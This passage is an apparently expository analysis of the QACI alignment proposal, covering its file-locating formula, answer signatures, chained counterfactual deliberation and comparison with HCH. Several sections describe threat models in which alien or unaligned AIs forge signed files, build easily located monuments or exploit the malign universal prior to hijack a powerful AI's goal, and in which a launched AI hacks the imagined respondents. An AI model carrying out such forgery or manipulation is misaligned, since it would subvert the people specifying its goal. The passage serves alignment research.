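With all the parts in place, Loc takes four inputs: the universe α, a distribution δ over the world-states to search, the blob b with its length of n bits, and the shared string ξ. It returns weights for insertion functions. An insertion function γ (gamma) takes any blob of n bits and returns the world-state that contains it, so the rest of QACI can use γ without handling f, g or τ. In slightly simplified notation, the weight of γ is

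Loc(α, δ, b, ξ)(γ) = Σ K(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · 2^(−n) · SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / [R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, g(b′, τ))]

where K(f, g | ξ) is the simplicity weight of the pair given the shared string. The sum runs over all f, g, ω, τ and b′ that meet these conditions:

- f(ω) = (b, τ), and no other world-state that f splits in this way has a higher weight in δ, a rule that is meant to select the copy closest in time;
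- γ(b″) = g(b″, τ) for every blob b″ of n bits;
- f(γ(b″)) = (b″, τ) for every such blob, which is the round-trip condition.

The factor 2^(−n) turns the sum over replacement blobs into an average. In the four-bit world there are four replacements, so each counts for a quarter. Suppose that the natural pair has a simplicity weight of 2^(−20), that the world-state has a weight of 0.01, that SimilarPasts averages 0.02 over the four altered worlds, and that f and g always take ten steps between them. The insertion function then gets

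2^(−20) × 0.01 × 0.02 / 10 ≈ 2 × 10^(−11)

The number is tiny, but only comparisons between such numbers matter. The total weight of all the insertion functions measures how well the blob has been located in that universe. A universe that doesn't contain the file gets a low total and has little influence on the AI's goal.

### An address or a copy

Whether Loc finds the real file depends mostly on the relative lengths of two kinds of program. In the first kind, f reads the real file using an address of *a* bits, which includes everything f needs to get from raw physics to the right part of the right computer's memory. The second kind works like the keyed pair in the table. Its f goes to a blank region of the world, where every bit is 0, and adds a copy of the file stored in its own code. Its g subtracts the copy before writing to the region, so the pair passes the round-trip test. This takes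 n bits, plus a little code to find the blank region.

Under the squared prior the honest program has a weight of about 2^(−2a) and its rival about 2^(−2n). The honest program is therefore ahead by a factor of

2^(2(n − a))

The file has to be longer than its address for the factor to exceed 1. With a 20-bit file and a 12-bit address, the factor is 2^16, or 65,536. With a 10-bit file and the same address, it is 2^(−4), so the rival has 16 times as much weight.

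A plain English question would fail this test. The sentence "what should the utility function be?" takes up 288 bits, so if an address needs 1,000 bits, a program that contains the sentence as a constant is favored by a factor of 2^1,424 over one that uses the address. For a gigabyte of noise, the program that uses the address is favored by a factor of 2^15,998,000,000, even if the address needs a million bits. The noise has to be incompressible as well as long. If an algorithm had expanded a 256-bit seed into the whole gigabyte, a program could contain just the seed and the algorithm, which could easily be shorter than an address.

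By the same arithmetic, the rival would beat the honest program every time if the weight of a world-state halved at every step. The rival can use a blank region near the beginning of the universe, so it is penalized only for containing a copy of the file, by a factor of 2^(−16,000,000,000). The honest program can't locate the file until Cindy's computer exists, and our universe has surely taken far more than 16 billion steps to get there, so its penalty would be larger. With quadratic decay, the weight of a file that appears at step 10^200 is divided by 10^400. That is about the same penalty as for 664 bits of code, far less than the penalty for the rival's gigabyte copy.

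The comparison so far leaves out how quantum branching divides the weight. If the file comes from fair quantum noise, creating it splits the world into 2^n branches of equal weight, only one of which contains this exact file. The honest program has to use that branch, which has 2^(−n) of the weight that existed before the split. The rival can use the world before the split, because its blank region already existed then.

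SimilarPasts makes matters worse for the honest program, because it multiplies the weights of two of these thin branches, giving a factor of about 2^(−2n). The rival's altered worlds may never occur, but one replacement in 2^n leaves its world unchanged, and that case alone gives it an average of about 2^(−n). The balance of the exponents is then

2(n − a) − n − n = −2a

so, on a literal reading of the formula, the rival wins, however long the file is.

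If earlier events instead fixed every bit of the file, there would be no split and the honest program would keep its full advantage, but the laws of physics would never produce the altered worlds. True quantum noise gives the most natural counterfactuals but makes the file hardest to find. A version of SimilarPasts that compared histories without multiplying in the branch weights would leave the honest program ahead by at least 2^(n − 2a), still an enormous margin for a gigabyte file.

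## Is the file unique enough, and what if the wrong copy is found?

QACI identifies Cindy's desk by the file on it, so the scheme fails if the search finds the same bits somewhere else. A gigabyte of noise is long enough that it is very unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance, but anyone who has the file can copy it in seconds.

### Chance duplicates

If N places each hold n random bits, the expected number that match a given file by luck is

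N × 2^(−n)

A generous estimate of N divides the observable universe into cubes one Planck length across (about 10^(−35) metres, far smaller than physicists can measure) and counts every cube again at each Planck time since the Big Bang. That gives about 10^246 places, or 2^817. A file of only 1,000 bits would have an expected 2^(−183) duplicates among them.

Different programs could also read the same place in different ways, which adds chances of a match. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits. Even if every program reads every place, the expected number of matches for a gigabyte file is below 2^(1,000,818 − 8,000,000,000).

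The signature on Cindy's answer is long enough by itself to make the file unique. Leake and Persson set its length at 2^31 bits, or 256 MiB, which leaves about 732 megabytes of a one-gigabyte answer file for what she writes. They say that if a signature this long isn't enough, something is fundamentally wrong with the scheme and no manageable larger size would help. This seems right as far as chance matches are concerned.

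An infinite universe would still contain chance duplicates, because N has no limit there. Leake calls them "Boltzmann blobs", after the idea that randomly moving particles would eventually assemble a brain. They hardly matter as long as the real file gets much more weight than a chance duplicate, which depends on where the real file's bits came from.

### Backups and other accidents

The scheme itself makes exact copies of the file. The bits are in the first program's memory, then on the disk, then on Cindy's screen, and perhaps in an automatic backup. The AI's goal also contains the file as a constant, so launching the AI puts another copy in the AI's memory.

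Suppose the search finds a backup that the computer made an hour after Cindy opened the file. Replacing the bits there puts the question on a disk that nobody looks at. Cindy has already read gibberish in the original file, so she writes no answer.

This is a naive mislocation, an accident that nobody arranged. An adversarial mislocation is one that some agent has set up to influence the AI. Leake writes that the naive kind is "hopefully not a huge deal", because the final score combines many candidate locations by weight, and the signal from the right ones should outweigh the noise from the wrong ones.

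One step in the formula makes this harder to rely on. For each candidate location of the question, Leake and Persson scale the weights of the resulting scoring functions so that they add up to 1. They do this to avoid penalising a location whose answer is very hard to find, as it may be after a long deliberation. But the scaling also removes the penalty for locations that have no real answer. Suppose the answers found from Cindy's desk have a total weight of 10^(−9), and those found from the backup have a total of 10^(−40), all of it from contrived programs that construct a signed answer themselves. After scaling, both totals are 1, so the backup counts for less than the desk only if it was harder to find as a question file.

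The simplest made-up answers that evaluate to a scoring function probably give every action the same score, which adds a constant to the average and leaves the ranking unchanged. Slightly less simple ones might rank actions by their length, and if many of them use the same rule, their effects won't cancel out. Cindy would be wise to switch off her backups, since they make extra copies of the file.

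### Who would forge a file?

Leake suspects that three kinds of agent might forge the question file: alien superintelligences, unaligned AIs built on Earth, and AIs that come out of QACI itself. A forger would set up a copy of the file with a respondent who gives high scores to the actions the forger wants. If the search settles on that copy, a powerful AI on Earth would pursue the forger's goals.

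The launched AI would gain from a forged respondent that gives every action a score of 1. The AI outputs only one action, but that action could start a project to build forgeries all over the galaxy, so the safeguards have to ensure that none of the forgeries count.

### Signing the answers

Cindy's question file is random, but her answer is not. It might be a short expression followed by hundreds of megabytes of zeros, which a program could easily print without finding it in the world. A character in Leake's dialogue notices that the search would return whichever answers are easiest to find, whether or not anyone wrote them. The procedure therefore puts a signature in front of whatever she writes:

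Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π ∥ q′) ∥ π

Here π is the content of her answer, q′ is the question she found in the file, and ∥ joins two strings end to end. ExpensiveHash computes a fingerprint of the joined string. Because the question is part of the input, a file signed as an answer to one question doesn't pass as an answer to another.

Leake and Persson don't specify a particular function, but they require three things of it:

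- The AI must be unable to afford to compute it by any method, including tricks that only a superintelligence would think of, while people can still compute it outside the AI.
- Computing it must take longer than the correct versions of the locating programs could afford to run.
- It should tend to be collision-resistant, meaning that two different inputs with the same hash are very hard to find.

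The requirement about running time is harder to meet than it looks. A locating program has to output the rest of the universe as well as the file, and the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so the program needs at least that many steps. No ordinary computer on Cindy's desk could take 10^80 steps in a week, so a locating program also has enough time to compute any ordinary hash that she can.

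Leake and Persson's own example avoids this problem. They suggest a hash that requires a quantum computer, while the AI is restricted to classical ones. The locating programs are also classical, and simulating 1,000 qubits by brute force takes around 2^1,000 steps, or 10^301. The example assumes that no classical shortcut exists and that Cindy has access to a large quantum computer.

The hash provides less security than the word "signature" suggests. A digital signature depends on a secret key, and this scheme has none. Anyone with the right hardware can sign any answer to a known question, and the first question is a fixed English sentence. In the dialogue, Leake considers also hashing information closely tied to our world, but the later formula leaves this out. The first observation file could serve as that information because it is older than the question, but the random file couldn't,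 because it doesn't exist in the world where the question has replaced it. Hashing the observation file as well would stop forgers who had never seen it, but not an AI on Earth with a copy.

### Taking the earliest match

A later AI could produce trillions of signed fakes. For each locating program, Loc therefore keeps only the highest-weight world-states in which the program finds its file. Weight falls with time, so these should be the earliest ones. If an AI puts a copy of the question file back into Cindy's laptop ten years later, a program that reads the laptop's memory will still locate the original.

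But the rule only compares places that the same program can read. Suppose that finding the file in Cindy's laptop takes an address of 1,000 bits, and that an AI later builds a huge monument that displays the same file and needs an address of only 900 bits. A program that reads the monument finds nothing earlier there, so the monument counts as its earliest match. Under the squared simplicity prior, the shorter address is worth a factor of 2^200. If the real file appeared a day after the search's starting point and the monument a century after it, being late costs the monument a factor of about 1.3 billion, or 2^30. It still wins by 2^170. (This leaves aside how quantum branching divides the weight.)

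For answers, the rule is weaker still. The formula searches separately for the earliest world-state containing each possible answer. Cindy's answer and a forger's answer are different strings, so the formula never checks which came first. If the fake appears a century after the question and Cindy's answer a day after it, the fake is again penalized by a factor of 1.3 billion, the same penalty as for 15 extra bits of code. The forger can make up for that by storing the fake in a slightly simpler place.

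This differs from the dialogue, where the earliest answers are supposed to come mostly from the user and the later AIs to lose. A rule closer to that description would have each locating program look for any correctly signed answer and keep only the first one it finds, though the monument would still be a problem.

### Placing the question between two observations

The two observation files are meant to tie the search to our world. Besides the explanation of QACI and the copy of Wikipedia, Leake and Persson would probably include the AI's code, other large parts of the internet and a language model. In the dialogue, the second file is mostly the first with newer material added. The formula uses them as follows:

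1. Starting from the beginning of the universe, find a world-state that contains the first observation file.
2. In the future of that world-state, find the question file.
3. Also in the future of that world-state, find the second observation file.
4. Discard the combination unless the second observation comes after the question.

The last condition compares two numbers. With F(x, y) as the extent to which y lies in the future of x, and with ω_q and ω_2 as the world-states that contain the question and the second observation, it requires

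F(ω_q, ω_2) > F(ω_2, ω_q)

Searching only between the two observations would be more natural. But Loc takes one distribution over time and looks for the first match in it, so it can't easily combine "after this" with "before that". A character in Leake's dialogue calls the solution "a bit hacky".

The observations help a great deal in ruling out accidental copies. A chance copy of the question on a dead planet has no Wikipedia before it or newer Wikipedia after it. The copy in the AI's memory appears only at the launch, when the second observation already exists, so pairing that copy with the original observation fails the test.

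However, a forger can copy all three files, and launching the AI copies them automatically because its goal contains the observations as well as the question. If the computer loads them into the AI's memory in the order people made them, a program can find the first observation, the question and the second observation there in the required order, using only one address. Replacing the question there would change the AI's instructions, and Cindy wouldn't see the new question. Loading the files in a different order would prevent this accident, but anyone could later make another set in the right order.

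Leake and Persson mention more elaborate versions that would also locate the action the AI returns, or its code as it runs, to tie the search more closely to the real AI. They aren't sure this would help much with the failures they worry about.

### Ignoring everything after the launch

The early idea was to count only intervals that come before the AI's first instance. This would be the strongest protection against forgery by the launched AI, if the search could be trusted to find the real first instance. But finding it is another blob-location problem, and an alien civilisation older than ours could have planted a fake one earlier. The rule also wouldn't stop an unaligned AI that someone else built before the launch from forging intervals.

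The published formula still uses the second observation to set a time limit for questions, but it drops the time limit for answers. It couldn't simply require the answer to come before the second observation, because that observation exists in the real world, while the answer exists in an altered world where Cindy found a question. In that world, she might take a week to answer and never make the second observation.

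So the imagined Cindy must know not to start the second program. If she did, the new AI's goal would refer to a question file containing one English sentence and a lot of zeros. Such a file is easy to find almost anywhere, and the AI could fill her future with signed answers of its own. She can easily follow this instruction, but the formula can't enforce it.

### Forging every file at once

The forgers discussed so far needed a copy of Cindy's file, but in a many-worlds universe a forger may not need one. An alien superintelligence that has never heard of Earth could build a machine that collects eight billion quantum-random bits, stores them somewhere very easy to describe, and reads them. The machine does nothing if the bits look like noise, but writes a signed answer that suits its builder if they contain a question. Cindy follows the same procedure. In one branch out of 2^8,000,000,000,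 the machine's file is identical to hers.

Leake leaves open whether this would work and asks for help from someone who understands physics better. The following calculation, which is not part of Leake's published work, is a rough inference from how the formula assigns weights and covers only the question file.

Let A be the total weight of the worlds in which Cindy's computer is about to collect its noise, and let *a* be the length of the address that finds her file. Let B and *b* be the same quantities for the forger's machine. If both files come from fair quantum noise, the matching branches get these weights:

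- Cindy: A × 2^(−n) × 2^(−2a)
- the forger: B × 2^(−n) × 2^(−2b)

Dividing one by the other gives Cindy an advantage of

(A / B) × 2^(2(b − a))

A gigabyte of quantum noise is no better than a kilobyte against this forger, because Cindy's own file was as improbable a draw as the forged one, so the file's length cancels out. If worlds with Cindy in them have a thousand times the weight of the forger's worlds, but the forger's address is 100 bits shorter, the forger is still ahead by a factor of about 10^57. SimilarPasts, the factor in Loc that compares histories, doesn't change this ratio, because it reduces both sides by the same power of two.

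If earlier events had completely determined Cindy's file, only the forger would have to guess, and Cindy's advantage would be larger by a factor of 2^n. But that would bring back the problem of counterfactuals that break the laws of physics. A forger with enough computing power could also work out the file by simulating our history, without having to guess.

The observation files offer a different kind of protection, because text is predictable. Suppose a file contains 20 gigabytes of text, or 160 billion bits, of which only 40 billion are a matter of chance given a civilisation like ours. Our history produces this text with probability 2^(−40 billion), while a machine that draws bits at random produces it with probability 2^(−160 billion). The machine's probability is lower by a factor of 2^(120 billion), far more than a short address could make up.

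But a forger with a good model of how civilisations write encyclopedias could draw plausible ones instead of drawing blindly, which would close most of the gap. If it simulated whole histories on a quantum computer with the correct weights, it would produce our Wikipedia as often as it occurs in nature, and the protection would disappear. So the observations make forgery much harder, but not impossible.

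Leake has a tentative idea for making forgery harder. An observation could be a collection of entries instead of a fixed file. The computer would fetch each entry, perhaps from the live internet, only when the AI looked it up, and the entry would stay constant once the AI had read it. A forger would then have to fake anything the AI might decide to check. The characters in the dialogue agree that the security risks of giving the AI this access probably rule the idea out. It would also mean redefining Loc, which requires a file of fixed length.

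### Forgers in simpler universes

The forgers could also live in another universe. Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior, which gives simpler programs more weight, may be "malign". Some short programs run universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of these. Its members could look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, predict everything correctly up to that point, and then supply a prediction that serves their own ends. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) estimates that specifying a universe with such beings might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes, compared with about a million to specify the decision they want to influence. The main reply, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that beings in a computable universe can't compute the universal prior, so they can't work out how to steer it. They could reason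 about a faster prior that people might use instead, but it would probably penalise slow programs, including the one that runs their universe. A commenter answered that influence takes less knowledge than that, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without building a second government.

The problem arises in a setting very like Cindy's in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, where a predictor has to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. QACI can't use the part of the reply about faster substitutes, because whatever shortcuts the AI takes, its goal still refers to the simplicity prior in the formula, which penalises running time only mildly. The part about not knowing how to steer the prior is more relevant, but a forger of blobs only has to make its files easy to find, which doesn't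 require calculating the prior.

Another reason for optimism about the prior in general doesn't apply to Cindy's counterfactual answer. One of the reviews of Xu's post points out that, given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. A malign program that makes false predictions therefore loses its influence. This guarantee depends on comparing predictions with what happens. Nobody observes what Cindy would have answered, so a forger can reproduce both observation files perfectly, give a false answer, and never lose any weight for it.

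Another of these reviews argues that the attack doesn't depend on the details of the universal prior, and that it threatens any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses have to account directly for what it observes. Such an AI needs rules that connect the physics of a universe to its own observations, and malign hypotheses gain an advantage by making those rules simpler. In QACI, the locating programs serve as these rules, and their lengths, *a* and *b*, count against them. A forger can therefore succeed by making a copy that a shorter program can locate, as in the monument example.

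Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument seriously but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The attackers' universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early, and have a lot of computing power to spare, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. These requirements make B smaller in the comparison above. B would have to be smaller by a factor of 10^60 to cancel an address that is 100 bits shorter, and nobody knows how long the addresses are.

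Leake hopes that the people in the imagined intervals will come up with a decision theory that makes any remaining forgeries harmless, and suggests combining the candidate scoring functions with a bargaining rule that resists threats. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes how the decision theory might work. If an agent refuses to do what its simulators want, they have no reason to simulate it. Another commenter replied that an agent can't easily ignore malign hypotheses, because to the agent they look like ordinary beliefs about the world. Cindy has an advantage because she can think about forgers without having to pick them out among her own beliefs. But the formula weights the locations before it uses her answer, so she can't remove a forger's weight.

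## How do repeated questions become a long deliberation?

Suppose the search finds Cindy's desk and swapping the file there works as intended. She still has only a day or a week to answer, so the original proposal gives her more time by sending her own answers back to her. The first file contains a request for a utility function that represents human values. Whatever Cindy saves becomes the next file, word for word, and she tries to improve on it. This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase, such as Leake's suggestion, "okay, i'm done for sure:". The formal mathematics after the phrase defines the AI's goal. The English notes in earlier answers never need to be interpreted, because the only test applied to each answer is whether it begins with the phrase.

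Every call starts with the same person, at the same desk and the same moment. In call 500, Cindy is no older than in the first and remembers nothing of the other 499, so any progress carries over only through the text.

Reading time limits Cindy more than storage does. Without the signature, an answer file holds about 732 megabytes, or some 120 million words. At 250 words a minute, she can read about 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so a full file would take her a thousand days. She therefore needs summaries, an index and good search tools. In the original proposal, the file can be a program, so each Cindy can add to a growing body of software and pass it on. But she has to trust anything she doesn't have time to check.

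The time she needs to catch up also affects how long an interval should be. If catching up takes her half a day, she has half of a one-day interval left for new work, but 93% of a one-week interval.

### Answers that contain further questions

Leake and Persson's version has no agreed phrase, because it treats every answer as mathematics. A function called EvalMath takes a text and tries to evaluate it as an object of a required type. As Leake and Persson define it, the result is a set containing that one object if this works, and the empty set if it doesn't. When the required type is a natural number,

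EvalMath("1+2") = {3}

EvalMath("hello") = ∅

Cindy eventually has to supply an action-scoring function. She could write one immediately, such as the function that gives every action a score of 0.5, which is valid but useless. She can also write an expression that refers to her own answer to a different file:

Ask("Week 2. Notes so far: …")

Here Ask stands for the scoring function that her answer to that file evaluates to. The value of her first answer is therefore the value of her second, which may depend on a third. The chain ends when one of the Cindys writes a function that makes no further calls. Her notes can be in plain English because they are inside quotation marks, so EvalMath treats them as a string of characters.

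The chain might also never end. If she passed on a file unchanged, the same person would read the same text at the same moment and pass it on again, and the first answer would never get a value. A week number at the top of each file prevents exact repetition, and an instruction to finish by week 1,000 prevents an endless chain.

An answer can contain several calls, too. Cindy might ask for three sets of notes on one problem and pass them all to a fourth call:

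A = Notes("Work on the plan. Copy 1.")

B = Notes("Work on the plan. Copy 2.")

C = Notes("Work on the plan. Copy 3.")

Ask("Continue from these three drafts: " ∥ A ∥ B ∥ C)

Notes works like Ask but returns text. In larger arrangements, the calls form a graph, and each call can draw on many earlier ones. The original proposal describes fifty separate chains, each starting from a different prompt, and a final call that receives all the results.

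The expression can include ordinary computations as well. Cindy could write a program that would need 10^100 years to run and have the next file begin with its output. Nobody has to run the program for the expression to have a value, just as 2 to the power of 10^100 is a definite number although nobody could write out its digits. In the next imagined week, she simply finds the output on her screen. Leake calls this a mathematical oracle. (An AI pursuing the goal would have to estimate such outputs.)

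This tool is powerful but dangerous for someone who can't inspect how it produced a result. A search through all short programs for the one that writes the best plan might find a program that acts as an agent with its own aims, and that program's output would go straight to Cindy. Leake's solutions include never running very large computations, and waiting until the imagined researchers have proved that any they run are safe. The definition doesn't require either precaution, so the user has to be careful.

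### The query function

A single call has a formula of its own, built from the parts that locate and sign files. In slightly simplified notation, Leake and Persson define the weight of an answer π to a question q′ as

QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, q′)(π) = Σ Loc(α, F(γ_q(q′), ·), Sign(π, q′), ξ)(γ_r)

where the sum runs over all the places γ_r where the answer might be. It works as follows:

1. The insertion function γ_q puts q′ where the random file was and returns the altered world.
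2. F(γ_q(q′), ·) gives the possible futures of that world, with their weights.
3. Sign(π, q′) turns the candidate answer into the exact bits that Cindy's computer would save.
4. Loc searches the futures for those bits, and the total weight of everything it finds is the weight of π.

With α, γ_q and ξ fixed, this is a function that takes a question and returns a weighted list of answers. The list is useful because the top answer may not evaluate to the required type, in which case the caller can discard it and go on to the next.

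The outermost call inserts the fixed first question, q₀′, and adds up the weights of all the answers that lead to the same scoring function u:

QACI₀(α, γ_q, ξ)(u) = Σ QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, q₀′)(π)

This sum includes each π for which EvalMath(π) = {f} and f(q, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ_q, ξ) = u. So Cindy's answer is a function f that takes the original question file q, the two observation files μ₁ and μ₂, and the details of where the search found her.

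For example, suppose there are four possible answers. One is a paragraph of prose with a weight of 5, which EvalMath rejects. Two are differently worded expressions for the same function, u, with weights of 3 and 1. The last gives another function, v, with a weight of 1. QACI₀ gives u a weight of 4 and v a weight of 1, and scaling turns these into 0.8 and 0.2.

Passing γ_q to f means that every call in the deliberation uses the same located question. A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether the user could instead write out the full definition again for each call. The inventor rejects this because each call would then have to search for the question again, and the errors might accumulate. Each call still runs its own search for the answer, which gives a forger a new opportunity every time.

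In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the file also contained a particular action and a hypothesis about the world, so Cindy would have to deliberate separately about every action. In the later version, she deliberates once to produce a function that covers all of them.

For nested calls, the dialogue uses a simpler rule and takes the heaviest answer that evaluates properly. This could go badly wrong if an answer's weight reflects how likely Cindy is to write exactly that text. Suppose she gives up 1% of the time and writes the function that scores everything 0.5. The other 99% of the time, she writes long, careful notes, in any of a trillion equally likely wordings. Each version of the notes then has a weight of about 10^(−12), so the answer she writes when she gives up is ten billion times heavier than any of them. She can avoid this by writing an expression that averages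 over the whole list. Each call then behaves like a random draw from the weeks she might have had, so its failure rate matters.

### How often a chain breaks

Early readers worried about accidents in a chain of millions of calls. A truck might hit Cindy on a walk, or she might drop a coffee cup on her keyboard and the AI might take the resulting gibberish as its goal. The 2023 formula handles both cases fairly well. If Cindy dies, she signs no answer, so that version of the week adds nothing to the list. If she submits gibberish, EvalMath would almost always reject it.

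The failures that matter more leave a valid answer behind. Cindy might misread her notes, leave out an important qualification or get a minus sign wrong. Suppose this happens in 1% of calls, and that one such failure ruins everything after it. A thousand one-week calls add up to about 19 years of thought, and the chain survives them with a probability of

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

Now suppose that three independent copies of Cindy work on each step, that each reads all three answers from the step before, and that one good answer is enough. A step fails only if all three copies fail, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. The chain survives with a probability of

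(1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.999

This takes 3,000 calls instead of 1,000, which matters little when nobody has to live through them. But one good answer is enough only if the next Cindy can tell which answer is good. She can if the answer comes with a proof that her computer can check. If the answer is an argument about what people should value, she may have to go with the majority.

| Arrangement at each step | Chance that a step fails | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
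|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Three copies, one good answer needed | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| Three copies, two good answers needed | 0.0003 | 0.74 |
| Five copies, three good answers needed | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| Any number of copies, all making the same error in one step per thousand | at least 0.001 | at most 0.37 |

The last row is the most worrying, because the copies are all the same person. Three calls with identical files count as one call, since they refer to the same list of answers, so the files have to differ slightly. The reply to the early readers suggested a thousand variations on each question and some way of filtering out garbled results. A different first line might change when Cindy leaves for lunch, and so whether she meets the truck, but it won't correct a mistaken belief she already had when she sat down.

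Redundancy also can't begin until a single Cindy sets it up. She receives the first question, and her answer has to define the graph. But the outermost formula keeps every valid first answer, so if 1% of them are bad, the bad ones have only 1% of the influence on the average score.

### Christiano's humans consulting HCH

Christiano had already described a similar arrangement in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that first appeared in 2016. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it the best precise specification of a person's enlightened judgment that he knew of, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

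Commenters asked how the consulting ever stops. If Hugh always passes on the question unchanged, the chain of Hughs never ends and nobody does any work. One reply was that he should break questions into smaller ones. To prove a theorem, Hugh works out that it would follow from three lemmas and asks the machine to prove each. The copy of Hugh who gets the first lemma divides it again, and so on until a copy receives a problem he can solve alone.

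Unlike Hugh, Cindy can't wait for a reply in the middle of her day, because nothing in her imagined room will answer. She has to save a file with her smaller questions and a note about how she planned to use the answers, so that the expression can pass everything to a later call. A graph of these calls can imitate Hugh's tree, although the Cindy who receives the answers doesn't remember asking the questions.

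In one respect, QACI is on firmer ground. The machine's answers depend on Hugh's, and his depend on the machine's, so several different sets of answers may fit the definition. A commenter's example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same universal answer. paulfchristiano agreed that there can be a whole class of solutions if the questions never reach a stopping point, and that somebody would have to do the work of ruling out the bad ones. Cindy's room contains no such machine. The file and the laws of physics determine what she types, so each question has only one weighted list of answers, and a circular expression merely fails to have a value. (The original proposal also considered letting the intervals communicate while they run, perhaps by video, which would bring the problem back.)

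Another objection to HCH applies fully to QACI. A commenter asked what HCH could achieve with a tree of ten levels if each person had one day and ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material without copying it out. He said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

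Cindy has a week, and she starts it knowing nothing in the previous 19 years of notes. She can build only on ideas that she can learn in a few days or use without understanding. Another commenter noted that HCH's ability to outperform people depends on some version of the *factored cognition* hypothesis, the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces and working on each separately. This is plausible for much of mathematics but less so for questions about what is valuable, where it's hard to say what a lemma would be.

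### Drift and persuasion

The restarts protect Cindy from changing gradually over the 19 years, so any drift has to happen in the notes. Christiano's hypothetical person might go mad alone with an infinite computer, but Cindy is always as sane as she was on the original morning.

Notes can change meaning over many summaries, though. "This works unless people disagree about X" becomes "this works" in a summary, and fifty summaries later nobody knows there was an exception. Since storage is plentiful, Cindy can keep the original documents and have some calls work through old questions again without seeing the earlier conclusions. She also has to decide what to do with a conclusion that looks absurd. It may be an error or a real discovery that takes more than a week to understand, and if she always rejects such conclusions, the deliberation will never get far from where it started.

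Passing on notes also selects for text that makes its reader pass it on. An argument that convinces every Cindy to copy it in full and give it priority will spread through the graph whether or not it is true. Such an argument could arise without anyone intending to deceive. This is the same problem as the universal answer, in a chain instead of a loop. When a character in Leake's dialogue raises "weird memetic selection effects", the inventor proposes redundancy. That helps if the other copies recognise the argument as bad, but they are all Cindy, and what persuades one will probably persuade the rest. A more candid reply in an earlier exchange offered no solution and said only that the problem seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. A mixed group of respondents, which the original proposal allows, would be a better defence because their weaknesses would differ.

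### A dangerous AI launched during the imagined week

Chaining also adds many more imagined weeks in which somebody could launch an unaligned superintelligence. Leake lists this danger as unsolved. Such an AI could work out what Cindy is doing and sign its own answer without needing her computer.

The date doesn't advance along the chain, so call 900 is no more dangerous than call 1. But each call runs through the same week again with small differences. If a launch happens in one version of the week out of 10,000, a chain of 1,000 calls has about a 10% chance of including at least one launch. With three copies at each step, the chance rises to 26%. Redundancy makes this threat worse because a hostile answer won't drop out as a failed one might. The next Cindy reads it alongside the honest answers, and a superintelligence may have chosen every word to persuade her. The reply to an early reader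 discusses having a thousand Cindys check each other's work, but says the AI could probably just hack them.

One in 10,000 may be optimistic, because the week comes just before the launch of an AI that can pursue QACI's goal. If one group is about to launch such a system, others may be close to launching one too.

Shorter intervals don't reduce the total risk, because the same 19 years of thought contain just as many dangerous days, with more handovers between them. Longer intervals need fewer handovers, but each one carries more risk. A reader suggested that the whole alignment community working together for six months would be more likely to succeed than one person with a few hours, but would amplify other problems. At the same weekly rate, each six-month call would have a 0.26% chance of including a launch.

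### In what sense QACI extrapolates anyone's volition

A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether QACI is like coherent extrapolated volition, but for actions. The inventor says she thinks of it as an implementation of that idea, because it lets the user run a long reflection.

The chain only partly meets the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition. It gives Cindy much more time, and the oracle and the observation files give her much more information. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* also lists perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The chain doesn't improve her self-control, and she knows herself better only as far as her notes describe her blind spots. Yudkowsky's original wording, as quoted in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also includes the condition that we "had grown up farther together". Cindy doesn't grow up any further, and she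 thinks apart from almost everyone whose wishes are supposed to count.

She could spend the 19 years working out how to combine everybody's wishes, but whether she would depends on her values.

The essay *Humans Reflecting on HRH* argues for leaving so much to the process. In each round, a person deliberates and produces an improved utility function and an improved method of reflection for the next round. The essay argues that no method available to us could be better by more than a constant factor, because anyone who could think of a better one could also think of it inside the process and switch. QACI allows similar changes to the method, since an answer can contain any mathematics. Cindy could even direct the next call to someone else's desk, if the observation files included one that could be used to locate it.

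The argument compares QACI only with other methods that people could come up with. The essay's author accepts that there may be better outcomes that nobody starting from here would think of. The author also doesn't guarantee that the process converges, and worries that the reflection might oscillate forever. The same could happen to Cindy, with each week's notes reversing the previous week's conclusions. A deadline at week 1,000 would produce an answer, but it might only be the view she happened to hold that week.

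## How does the final answer guide an AI that is part of the world it reasons about?

Suppose that Cindy's imagined weeks end in an excellent scoring function. The AI that has to use it runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about, and most mathematical theories of rational choice don't cover that situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problem, illustrates it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He only sees the screen and acts through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to results and look for the presses with the best result. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she has to understand, she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and her own choices are among the facts she reasons about.

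Any real AI is an embedded agent, meaning it is in Emmy's position. Its memory, its inputs and the hardware it reasons with are physical parts of the world, so an AI that can change the world can change them too.

### Why good observations make a bad goal

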